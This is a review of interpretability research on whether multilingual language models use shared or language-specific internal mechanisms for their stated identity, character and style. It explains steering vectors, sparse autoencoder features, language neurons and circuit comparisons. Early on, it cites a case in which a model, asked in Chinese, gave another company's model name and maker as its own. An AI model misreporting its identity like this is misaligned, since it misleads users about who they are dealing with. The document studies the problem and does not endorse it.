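# Whether language models use the same internal machinery for identity and style in different languages

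## The question and the parts of a model it concerns

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Most current models work in many languages, and a company that offers an assistant usually offers the same one, under the same name, in all of them. Suppose one customer asks the assistant in English who it is and whether it can help with a letter to a landlord about a broken heater, and another asks the same in Chinese. Both should be given the same name and maker, and treated with the same courtesy. If either wants to put a small lie in the letter, the assistant should treat that request the same way in both languages.

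The AI company Anthropic, for example, states this aim in the document that describes the character it intends its model Claude to have. It wants Claude's character and values to stay "fundamentally stable" while tone and approach adapt, much as people adjust their style or language to the listener but keep the same nature. But *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a survey of how models introduce themselves, records a reply in Chinese in which one of Anthropic's models gave its name as Qwen and its maker as the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud.

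Neither a bad reply like that one nor a good reply shows what happened inside the model. A model that is courteous in both English and Chinese may use the same internal parts in each language or different ones. The difference matters to anyone who trains and tests a model mostly in one language and then releases it in many.

### Three possible arrangements

The model could use the same mechanism to make its replies courteous in English and in Chinese. A developer who used English examples to make the model more courteous would then get the same change in Chinese without using any Chinese examples.

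The model could also have two separate mechanisms, one learned from English text and one from Chinese, that happen to produce similar manners. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) asks whether a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" run in parallel or whether all languages share some core. If the mechanisms were separate, a correction made in English would not change the model's behavior in Chinese, and each language would need its own training and tests.

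Or there could be a shared core with language-specific parts around it. The core would represent courtesy itself. Other parts would recognize courtesy in Chinese wording and express it in Chinese, which involves choices that English lacks, such as the one between the polite pronoun 您 and the ordinary 你. The division may run by layer, with language-specific early and late layers around shared middle ones, as *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes. A correction in English would carry over to Chinese to the extent that it changed the core. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which deals with subject-verb agreement, calls this kind of view a middle ground. Almost anything between the two extremes fits that description, so "partly shared" is informative only with some account of which parts are shared, how much, and whether they produce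 the behavior.

Comparing replies is not enough to distinguish between the three. Separate mechanisms can give matching replies when they come from similar training text, and a shared mechanism can give different replies if it gets a weaker signal from one of the languages. Consistency between replies also differs from accuracy and from attention to the user. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) points out that a model can answer 60% of questions correctly in each of two languages and fail on entirely different questions. Likewise, a model that gives a Mexican user the answer typical of the United States in every language is perfectly consistent but ignores the user's background.

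### Name, character and style

A model may use the same machinery across languages for some things it does and not for others. Stated identity is the name and maker a model gives when asked who it is. A persona is the character a model presents, including its traits (such as honesty or a habit of flattery), its manner and its account of itself. Style is how a model says something, including its formality, figures of speech and emotional tone.

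A persona is distinct from the network that produces it. Anthropic suggests that the name "Claude" may best refer to one character among the many that the network can compute. The same network can also write a villain's lines in a play.

A finding about one of these may not hold for the others. A model may learn its own name as an isolated fact, like the capital of Peru, and a fact that appears mostly in English training text may be weak in Chinese. The model that called itself Qwen could still be as honest and polite in Chinese as it is in English. Traits show in the content of whole replies, including what the model agrees to do and what it admits to not knowing. Style depends on a language's grammar and vocabulary, so it probably has some language-specific parts even if the model has the same character in every language. The goals also differ. A model's name should stay the same across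 languages, and in most cases its values should too, but a Chinese business letter may rightly be more formal than its English counterpart.

The lines between the three are not sharp. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which presents a method for finding the internal patterns behind character traits, includes politeness and humor among the traits, and much of both shows in the wording. Name and character may also have a common cause. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, an earlier survey of the same kind, notes that training one model on the outputs of another can pass on behavioral traits along with the name. If that happened mainly through Chinese text, a wrong name in Chinese could come with a somewhat different character. This possibility is a reason to test both name and character, but it is too weak to justify inferring one from the other.

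### From tokens to directions

A reply to the English-speaking customer might turn from formal to casual halfway through: "I would be pleased to assist you with this matter. No worries, we'll sort it out!" Something in the model would have changed between the first full stop and the word "No".

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer, the design behind most language models, processes them. Each token first becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers that alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers. A last step turns the vector into a score for every token that might come next. Researchers usually count an attention layer and the MLP layer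 that follows it as one layer. By that count, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

The vector that runs through the stack is the residual stream. No layer replaces it. Each one reads from it and adds its own result:

stream after a layer = stream before it + output of that layer

The stream at any point is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. At the full stop after "matter", the stream at first holds little more than the fact that the token is a full stop. By the upper layers, it must hold enough information about the conversation, the language and the tone for "No" to score higher than "Please".

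Attention layers move information between tokens. If the customer had opened with "hey, quick one", an attention layer could carry that cue to the point where the model is about to write. MLP layers process each token's stream separately and are made up of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a simple function to it, which in the simplest case replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, one number for each token. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream. The activation of a neuron involved in casual tone might stay near zero throughout "pleased to assist you" and rise sharply at the full stop before "No worries". An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers.

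The numbers in the stream have no meaning one by one. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, together with the weights that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors in the residual stream whose strength tracks some property. One way to get a direction for casual tone is to collect casual and formal replies, record the stream during each, and subtract:

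casual direction = average stream over casual replies − average stream over formal replies

Anthropic finds its persona vectors by taking the same kind of difference, between replies that show a trait and replies that do not. Once the direction is known, a researcher can measure casualness at every token by how far the stream points along it. In the example, casualness should be low in the first sentence and higher in the second. The researcher can then repeat the procedure with Chinese replies and check whether the two directions point the same way.

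A direction that tracks casual tone may still do nothing to produce it. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding the direction to the stream while the model writes. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) describes steering with the direction it studies as adding α · v̂ at a chosen layer, where v̂ is the direction at unit length and α sets the strength and the sign. With the casual direction, a positive α should make replies more casual and a negative α more formal. If it does, the direction has a causal effect on tone. If the direction from English replies also makes the model's Chinese more casual, that is stronger evidence of sharing than a similarity between two vectors. The evidence is still limited, because steering can change the tone through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

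### Features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of a language model. It rewrites each vector of activations as a sum of a few parts from a long list. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the sum as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the vector of activations, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of the corresponding direction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the sum of the f values, so nearly all of them are zero for any one token. Each unit of the autoencoder, with its direction and its activation, is called a feature. Researchers also use the word more loosely for any property of the text that a network represents.

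*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) presents two features from Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, that fit the running example. According to automatically written descriptions, one responds to conversational fragments, filler words and hesitations, and the other to the numbers, dates and proper nouns of formal or factual writing. The first might become active at "No worries". But Andrylie and colleagues class both features as English, so casual Chinese would have to show up mostly in other features, perhaps a Chinese counterpart or one that responds to casual writing in any language.

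### Why a list of neurons is not a circuit

Suppose a researcher finds that the same sixty neurons are highly active at the start of "No worries" and at the matching place in a Chinese reply. This overlap alone doesn't show that the model has one mechanism for casual tone. Some of the neurons may respond to short sentences or exclamation marks, which often come with casual writing, and have no effect on tone. Switching neurons off one at a time would identify those, but it wouldn't show where each remaining neuron gets its input or which later parts of the model use its output.

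A circuit is a set of connected parts that together compute a behavior, with the connections traced. The idea goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020), which argued for studying networks through their features and the connections between them. The connections can overturn what a list of neurons suggests, because the same neurons may be connected differently in each language. In English, one neuron might detect the customer's casual tone and pass that signal to a second neuron, which raises the score of "No". In Chinese, both neurons might be active, but the second might take its input from elsewhere. Two languages may also share a mechanism even when their lists have few neurons in common. Most of the listed neurons may be language-specific detectors that feed the same few units, which may settle the tone in both languages.

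Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same but Different*, ask whether a model uses shared internal circuitry for a grammatical process that two languages have in common. Persona and style are harder to study at the level of circuits. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that its tracing method captured only a fraction of a model's computation even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of some tens of words. Courtesy or warmth can extend over hundreds of words, so these limits are probably one reason why most research on persona and style studies sets of neurons or single directions instead of circuits.

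### Neurons with several meanings

Neurons are also hard to compare across languages because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Someone comparing casual English with casual Korean would find this neuron active in both and could count it as shared machinery for casual style. But the neuron may be responding to dialogue in the English text and to the language itself in the Korean text, in which case formal Korean would activate it just as well.

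One explanation is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) study networks that represent more properties than they have neurons. Such a network gives each property a separate direction, spread over many neurons. Because these directions are only almost at right angles, when one property is present, others seem to be slightly present too. This interference matters little when the properties rarely occur together. Languages seem to meet this condition, since most texts are in one language, so a neuron used for both English dialogue and Korean text will seldom have to represent both at once.

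Such neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron turns on for only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average error of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.7. Because this error is lower, training favors the neuron with two meanings, even though the situations are unrelated.

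Andrylie and colleagues use sparse autoencoders because neurons with several meanings make it hard to separate language-specific units from units that work across languages. Autoencoder features tend to have fewer meanings, but they depend on how many features the researcher lets the autoencoder use. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons. A small autoencoder may have room for only one casual-writing feature, while a larger one has separate features for casual English and casual Chinese. The same model would then appear to handle casual style with shared machinery if studied with the small autoencoder, but with language-specific machinery if studied with the larger one.

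## How a multilingual model divides its work between languages

When a customer writes in Chinese about a broken heater, the model has to read the Chinese, work out what the customer wants and write a reply in Chinese. Many researchers think a multilingual model does this in roughly that order, with language-specific layers at the start and end and shared layers in the middle. In that case, the machinery for courtesy or the model's name would probably serve every language if it were in the middle layers, but might serve only one if it were near either end.

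### Neurons tied to one language

Much of this picture dates from 2024, when two groups looked for language-specific neurons. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, recorded how often each neuron in several models was active on Wikipedia text in each of up to seven languages. They used an entropy score to select the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in one or two languages. In the largest version of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, about 23,000 neurons qualified. About 7,000 of these were in the second layer, compared with about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47 and more than 1,000 in each of the last four layers. English had 836 such neurons, while each of the other six languages had roughly 5,000 to 6,000. Tang and colleagues suspect that English has few neurons of its own because it dominates Llama 2's training text.

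They then switched off the Chinese neurons by setting their activations to zero. The average score GPT-4 gave the model's Chinese answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 4.30 to 2.46. Switching off random neurons instead lowered it only to 4.18. One of the prompts asked the model to describe the feelings of a climber at the top of Mount Everest. Without its neurons for simplified Chinese, the model used traditional characters and English phrases in its answer, but it still described an excited climber on the summit. This is only one example, but it suggests that these neurons affect the language of a reply more than its content or mood.

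Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, studied six languages and also found language-specific neurons mainly in the first and last few layers. When they fixed the German neurons of a small multilingual model, XGLM-564M, at values typical of German text, the model wrote German in 95 of 100 attempts from an empty prompt, up from none. The effect was weaker in Llama 2, where the average success rate over the six languages rose from 14.5% to 35.7%.

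Kojima and colleagues' lists of neurons for any two languages overlapped by less than 5%. Their way of choosing neurons makes a low overlap likely, so this is weak evidence that a model handles each language with separate machinery. They scored each neuron on how well its activation separates one language from the other five. A neuron that is active in both French and Spanish separates neither of them well, so it tends to be left off both lists. Tang and colleagues used a score that allows a neuron to count for two languages, and about 25% of their Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same. Kojima and colleagues' lists for those two languages in XGLM-564M share 27 of 2,000 neurons, or about 1%. The two groups also studied different models, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference. Both groups were looking for neurons that tell languages apart, and their lists cover about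 1% of each model or less, so the results don't show how much of the rest works in every language.

### Into the shared space and out again

The two groups located language-specific neurons and showed that they affect the output. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, propose what these neurons do. They compared English with Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian in Llama 3 8B and two other models, each with 32 layers. In the early layers, each language's residual streams formed a separate cluster. Toward the middle layers, the clusters moved together, and sentences with the same meaning ended up close to each other. In the last layers, the clusters separated again. Tezuka and Inoue call the region where the clusters meet the "shared semantic space".

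Their hypothesis is that certain neurons push the stream into this region and others push it out, each by adding its fixed vector. To find the neurons responsible for Japanese, Tezuka and Inoue computed two centers at each layer. The Japanese center is the average stream over Japanese sentences. The shared center is the average over Japanese sentences and their English translations together. They then took the stream just before the MLP layer, added the contribution of one neuron and checked whether the stream got closer to the center in question:

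score = closeness to the center with the neuron's contribution − closeness without it

Closeness here is cosine similarity, and the score is an average over 1,000 sentences. In layers 1 to 20, the researchers looked for neurons that push toward the shared center, which the paper calls Type-1 and this report calls "inbound". In layers 21 to 32, they looked for neurons that push toward the Japanese center (Type-2, or "outbound").

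Suppose a customer writes in Japanese that the heating is broken. In the early layers, the stream is close to the streams for other Japanese sentences, whatever their topic. Inbound neurons then move it toward where the stream for the English sentence "The heating is broken" would be. In the middle layers, the model infers that the customer probably wants a repair. Finally, outbound neurons, most of them in the last layer, push the stream back toward Japanese, so that Japanese words get the highest scores.

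Tezuka and Inoue tested this by switching off the 1,000 highest-scoring inbound neurons, about 0.2% of all neurons in the model. Normally, the middle layers' representation of a Japanese sentence is much more similar to that of its English translation than to that of an unrelated English sentence. With those neurons off, most of that difference disappeared. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

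The model also got worse at answering questions, though the pattern doesn't quite fit the hypothesis. On questions it had answered well, it had scored about 0.65 out of 1. That score fell by 0.49 in Italian and 0.41 in Dutch, but only by 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. The Japanese and Korean scores should have fallen most if inbound neurons mainly carry distant languages toward English. Perhaps the Italian and Dutch lists contain many neurons that the model needs for any text. Or perhaps answers in Japanese and Korean rely less on the shared space. Tezuka and Inoue found that these two languages never fully converged with English, even in the middle layers.

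Overlap was much higher here than in the earlier work because Tezuka and Inoue chose neurons by their effect on the stream and did not require them to be exclusive to a language. Of all the inbound neurons on either the Italian or the Dutch list, 75% were on both, compared with 51% of outbound neurons. For Japanese and Dutch, the figures were 39% for inbound neurons and 23% for outbound. It makes sense that inbound neurons overlap more, since they all push toward the same place.

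### Is the shared space English?

Tezuka and Inoue assume the shared space is centered on English and build this into their definition of the shared center. Some researchers take the closeness to English to mean that the model in effect translates everything into English and reasons there. Others think it works with concepts that belong to no language but lean toward English because most of the training text is English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* supports the second view. Its researchers trained models on different mixtures of languages, and the models trained without English developed the same kind of shared structure.

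The experiments in *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) also support the idea of concepts that work across languages. The researchers had EuroLLM, a small model for mainly European languages, translate the word for "mill" from Spanish to English, from Polish to Russian and between other pairs, and averaged the streams at that word. They then had it translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, but replaced the stream at that word with the average for "mill". In their example, the model writes *moulin*, the French for "mill", whereas the output should have made no sense if the average held only Spanish or Polish wording. For most of the language pairs they tried, this replacement gave the intended word at least as often as simply asking the model to translate it.

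Körner and colleagues repeated the test on 26 versions of EuroLLM saved during its training. The shared concepts appeared early, but how well each language connected to them depended on its share of the training text. In the main phase of training, that share ranged from about 1% for Estonian and Finnish to 50% for English.

### Sharing in newer models

The balance between shared and language-specific parts also seems to change from one generation of models to the next. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili. They use the word "neuron" for any row or column of a model's weights, including those in attention layers. A neuron counts as related to a language if removing it noticeably changes the model's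 output on text in that language. It is shared if this holds for all six languages. Otherwise Chen and colleagues call it exclusive. From these counts they compute

shared-neuron ratio = number of shared neurons ÷ average number of exclusive neurons per language

Within a series of similar models, such as Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio rose with each generation. It also rose with the models' scores on multilingual tests of knowledge and mathematics, with an average correlation of 0.92. A series may contain only three models, so even a correlation this high is limited evidence.

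Shared neurons also became more important in later models. Chen and colleagues removed either the shared or the exclusive neurons from a model and measured how much worse it predicted text, per neuron removed. In the first Llama and the Qwen1.5 models, a shared neuron mattered about as much as an exclusive one. In the Qwen2.5 models, removing shared neurons often did several orders of magnitude more damage. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of abstract thought that doesn't depend on any language. But some shared neurons may do basic work, such as keeping the numbers in the stream within a normal range, and removing those would ruin the output in every language even if they played no part in representing concepts.

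The label "exclusive" can also mislead, because a neuron that matters in five of the six languages but not in Swahili counts as exclusive in all five. The ratio therefore understates sharing between related languages, and it would fall if the researchers added a seventh language that the model handles poorly. None of the 20 models has more than about 9 billion parameters, and the newest dates from early 2025, so it is unclear whether the trend extends to the much larger models of late 2026.

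### Language at every depth

*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, October 2026) challenged the idea that the middle layers hold only meaning, whatever the language. Martins and Dunn ran European Parliament speeches in Portuguese, Spanish and French through Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, and averaged the residual stream over each sentence. Then they computed a center for each language and checked which center each sentence was closest to. At layer 8, as at layers 1 and 16, 98% or 99% of sentences were closest to the center of their own language. If the middle layers held only meaning, a Spanish sentence should have been about equally close to all three centers.

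They also trained a simple classifier to recognize about 200 languages from the stream. Its F-score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88, so the language was almost as easy to identify in the middle of the model as at either end.

This result is compatible with shared meaning, as Martins and Dunn acknowledge. The residual stream is a sum, so it can hold both kinds of information at once:

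stream ≈ part for the meaning + part for the language

If the model adds roughly the same "Spanish" vector to every Spanish sentence, those sentences will form a cluster, and a classifier will recognize them at any layer. The part of the representation that encodes meaning can still be the same as in Portuguese. Comparing distances to cluster centers doesn't distinguish this case from one where the two languages have nothing in common. Llama 3.2 1B may also be a poor representative of larger models. Chen and colleagues chose it as their example of a model whose shared neurons have little special importance.

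Information about the language is useful throughout the model's processing, since the reply has to be in that language. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* (2026) studies what happens when a model switches language by mistake in the middle of a reply. It traces multilingual writing to two interacting processes, one that maintains the target language and one that represents the meaning. The three-stage picture should therefore be corrected to say that the middle layers seem to share much of their work between languages while still having access to information about the language in use. A middle layer could use that information to treat customers who write in Chinese differently from those who write in English. A classifier's ability to detect the language doesn't show whether the model does this.

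### Two comparisons of circuits

The evidence so far concerns sets of neurons and the positions of streams. Two groups of researchers have also compared how parts of a model work together in different languages.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes a sentence such as "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. According to Anthropic, the circuits were similar in all three. The model has to combine three pieces of information: the sentence asks for an opposite, the word is "small", and the answer should be in a particular language. Features tied to one language were mostly near the input and output, and those that worked across languages were mostly in the middle.

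Lindsey and colleagues then changed one piece at a time, replacing the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", "small" with "hot", or one language with another, and the answer changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the three pieces are separable and that the meaning features have the same function in each language. However, some changes took effect only when the new features were about four times as strong as normal, so the features may capture only part of the mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on language-independent circuits more than a smaller, less capable model did, which is consistent with the trend that Chen and colleagues found.

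Zhang and colleagues compared English and Chinese on two grammatical tasks. In one, the model must complete "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work on an English model had traced a circuit for this task made up of attention heads, the separate units in an attention layer. Some heads detect that "Susan" occurs twice, a second group suppresses attention to that name, and a third group copies the remaining name.

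BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, used nearly the same attention heads in the same roles for English and Chinese. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each head was highly active, and the correlation between the two languages was 0.72. The correlation between this task and an unrelated one, both in English, was 0.48. That serves as a baseline, because some heads are evidently active whatever the task.

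The other task involved a grammatical difference. English needs a past tense in "Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked", while the Chinese verb stays the same. In Qwen2-0.5B, heads that copy the verb were important in both languages, but two heads that favor past-tense forms were active mainly in English. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the last few MLP layers, English accuracy fell from 97% to 47%. In Chinese, the model's top choice was the right verb 25.1% of the time before the change and 24.2% after, though the low starting rate makes this half of the comparison weaker. Still, the results suggest that the model used a shared circuit for the common part of the task and added an English-specific step near the end.

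### Models that never shared any training

Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-2 small, trained on English, with a Chinese model of the same design. The two had learned largely the same circuit for the Susan-and-Mary task, with some differences in the heads that make wrong answers less likely. Similar circuits can therefore arise separately because they are a good way to solve the problem. Finding the same circuit for two languages in one model does not prove that the model learned it once and uses it for both.

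Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, published a broader test in August 2026. They used small models that had each learned from a single language, with no weights, vocabulary or training text in common. For an English and a German model, they ran the same sentences in translation through both and looked for a rotation W that turns the English streams into the German ones:

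make ‖XW − Y‖² as small as possible, with WᵀW = I

Each row of X is the English model's stream for one sentence, and the same row of Y is the German model's stream for its translation. Because WᵀW = I, W can rotate or reflect the set of streams but can't stretch or bend it. A good fit is therefore possible only if the two models already arrange sentences in much the same pattern. Across all the language pairs tested, the rotated stream was closest to the correct translation's stream 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without a rotation.

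Zhou and colleagues then tested whether one model could use what another had computed. They ran the English model on a prompt like "The capital of France is", took the stream at "France" and rotated it. They inserted the result at the country name while the German model processed the same kind of sentence about another country, such as Japan. In 85% of 870 such pairs, the German model gave a higher probability to the English model's answer, such as Paris. The rate was 98% when the inserted stream came from the German model itself, and about 50% for random vectors. Across the French, Spanish, Japanese, Chinese and German target models, the rates ranged from 66% to 85%.

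The 85% includes every case in which the probability of "Paris" rose, even if it rose too little to make "Paris" the top answer, though the paper describes these as cases in which the prediction flipped. The result shows that the German model can read the English state, but the figure probably overstates how often the answer would change.

The English and German models have no parts in common, yet they arrange their knowledge in a similar way. A similar arrangement of traits in English and Chinese within one model would therefore not be enough to show shared machinery. Without the rotation, the German model did worse than chance. Steering a model's Chinese replies with a direction from its English ones involves no rotation, so if it works, the two languages probably use some of the same parts.

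### What to expect for style and identity

If a model represents character the way it represents the meaning of "small", most of that representation should be shared across languages. Whether to put a lie in a letter to a landlord depends on what the request means, so the relevant features should be in the middle layers and respond in both English and Chinese. Style should be shared less, since it depends on each language's wording. Choosing between the formal 您 and the informal 你 (both "you") in Chinese may need its own late step, much as the past tense does in English, but both languages could share a representation of how formal the conversation is. Sharing should also be weaker for languages that have little training text or differ greatly from English.

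The model's name is closer to an isolated fact, and access to facts can differ by language. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap*, start from the observation that models can correctly answer an English question that requires combining several facts, then fail on the same question in another language. A model could likewise have learned its name but fail to retrieve it in Chinese, where the name of a Chinese model might be the more likely answer.

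Character and style might not be handled in the same way as facts and grammar. The capital of France is the same in every language, so a model benefits from storing it once, but manners differ between languages. If business letters in the Chinese training text are more formal than those in the English text, a model predicts both better when the language influences the tone. Since the language can be read at every layer, the model could adjust the tone at any of them, including the middle ones. It might then use the same direction for formality in English and Chinese but start from a different point along it in each.

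Much of the evidence comes from models that had only learned to predict text. Tang and colleagues mainly studied such models, to exclude the effects of later training. But an assistant's name and character come largely from that later training. If most of the examples used in it are in English, the model might tie the name and character to features that all languages share, or partly to features for English. Both would produce the same replies in English, so English examples alone would do little to favor the shared features, which would also work in Chinese.

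## How researchers find the neurons or features behind a behaviour

Tang and colleagues found far more overlap between their Chinese and Japanese neurons than Kojima and colleagues did, perhaps partly because the two groups scored neurons differently. The same difficulty arises with behaviors such as courtesy or prejudice, because researchers need a way to decide which neurons are involved in each language before they can compare them.

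Research on style, bias and character commonly uses four methods. Two rank neurons, one ranks the features of a sparse autoencoder, and one produces a direction.

### Activation probability entropy

Tang and colleagues introduced this method to find neurons for particular languages, but it works with any set of conditions. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, used it to look for neurons behind stereotypes. Their inputs were sentences with stereotypes about gender, age, religion and four other topics, plus neutral sentences from Wikipedia. For each neuron, they computed how often its activation was above zero in each condition. They divided these frequencies by their sum, which gives shares q that add up to 1, and then computed

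entropy = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + q₃ ln q₃ + …)

The entropy is low if the neuron is active mainly in one condition and high if it is equally active in all of them. The table shows invented numbers for four neurons.

| Invented neuron | Gender stereotypes | Age stereotypes | Religious stereotypes | Neutral text | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.39 |
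| C | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 1.09 |
| D | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Neuron A has shares of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so its entropy is 0, and the method would select it as a gender-bias neuron. Neuron B has four shares of ¼, so its entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39, the highest possible value for four conditions.

Neuron D is almost never active, but it has the same entropy as A because dividing by the sum removes the overall level of activity. Researchers therefore also set a minimum activity. In the largest Llama 2 model, Tang and colleagues required a neuron to be active on more than 51.5% of tokens in at least one language. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that the results depend heavily on such thresholds. Researchers also usually keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, which produces a list even if the model has no specialized neurons.

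The method also counts only whether an activation is above zero, not how large it is. If neuron B's activation were around 0.1 on neutral text and around 5 on gender stereotypes, its entropy would still be 1.39. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the full range of activation values in each language, including the negative values that many current models allow. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers replaced the activations of English neurons with typical values for other languages. This did no measurable damage when the neurons had been selected by two entropy-based methods, but clear damage when they had been selected by the new method. Tang and colleagues may therefore have found so few English neurons partly because of their method.

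### Integrated gap gradients

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, developed a method that starts from the model's output. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Women are always too sensitive about things" and the same sentence with "Men". The researcher removes that word, asks the model to fill the blank, and records the difference between the probabilities it gives the two words.

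The method then estimates how much each neuron contributes to the gap. It sets the neuron's activation to zero and raises it to its normal value a in 20 steps. At each step, it computes the slope, meaning how fast the gap changes as the activation changes:

score = a × average over the 20 steps of the slope of [P("Women") − P("Men")]

Since only this neuron's activation changes, the score is approximately the normal gap minus the gap with the neuron switched off. For example, if the gap were 0.30 normally and 0.20 without the neuron, the score would be about 0.10. Gamboa and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all their prompts and kept the 500 neurons with the highest totals. For Llama 3.1 8B, this took about 9 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 7 minutes for the entropy method.

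### Differences between two conditions

If there are only two conditions, a simple subtraction may be enough. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, looked for autoencoder features that respond to slang and gave each feature the score

difference = how often it is active in slang − how often it is active in literal language

A feature that is active at 40% of slang uses and 10% of literal uses would score 0.30. The researchers ranked 131,072 features by this score and kept the top 100 for each language. Unlike entropy, it tends to be higher for features that are active often, so a feature like neuron D would rank low even without a threshold. However, a feature with frequencies of 90% and 60% gets the same score as one with 30% and 0%, even though the second is much more specific to slang.

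In the last method, the researcher chooses a layer and subtracts average activations there instead of frequencies. The result is a direction, such as the one from formal to casual replies described earlier.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares the differences for individual pairs of examples with the overall direction, which is their average. Steering was less reliable when the individual differences pointed in many different directions.

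The direction also includes anything else that differs between the two sets of examples. If most of the casual letters are about broken heaters and most of the formal ones are about contracts, the "casual" direction will partly represent heaters. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured this effect on ten concepts by taking about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. The steering score of one mean-difference method fell from 0.565 with balanced topics to 0.306, and its directions had a cosine similarity of up to 0.849 with the topic direction. When the researchers used topic labels to remove the topic component, the score was 0.583. Such labels are rarely available, and the researcher may not know which topics are mixed in. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a mean-difference direction, computed from medical questions, that covers a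 wide range of unrelated topics.

### The same bias, two sets of neurons

Gamboa and colleagues compared the entropy and gradient methods by silencing, or switching off, the neurons that each one selected. They then tested the models with short scenes about two people from different groups. The question after each scene has no answer in the text, so the right choice is "unknown". The bias score is

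(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share of the other answers − 1)

The bias score is 1 if the model always chooses the stereotyped answer and 0 if it always chooses "unknown". Gamboa and colleagues averaged this score over the 150 stereotypes on which each model was originally most biased, giving more weight to those with the strongest bias. They also measured general ability before and after silencing the gradient-selected neurons, using the share of correct answers on knowledge tests in four languages.

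| Model | Original bias score | Entropy-selected neurons silenced | Gradient-selected neurons silenced | General ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.38 (−20%) | 0.07 (−85%) | 0.535 → 0.432 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.59 (−1%) | 0.47 (−22%) | 0.571 → 0.527 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 (−5%) | 0.29 (−26%) | 0.410 → 0.395 |

The gradient method was better at finding neurons that affect the biased answers. It didn't need more neurons than the entropy method, whose lists contained an average of 747 to 1,691 neurons for each type of bias. Silencing neurons sometimes made the bias worse, which the averages don't show. Turning off the entropy-selected neurons raised the German bias score by 43% in Llama and by 9% in Olmo.

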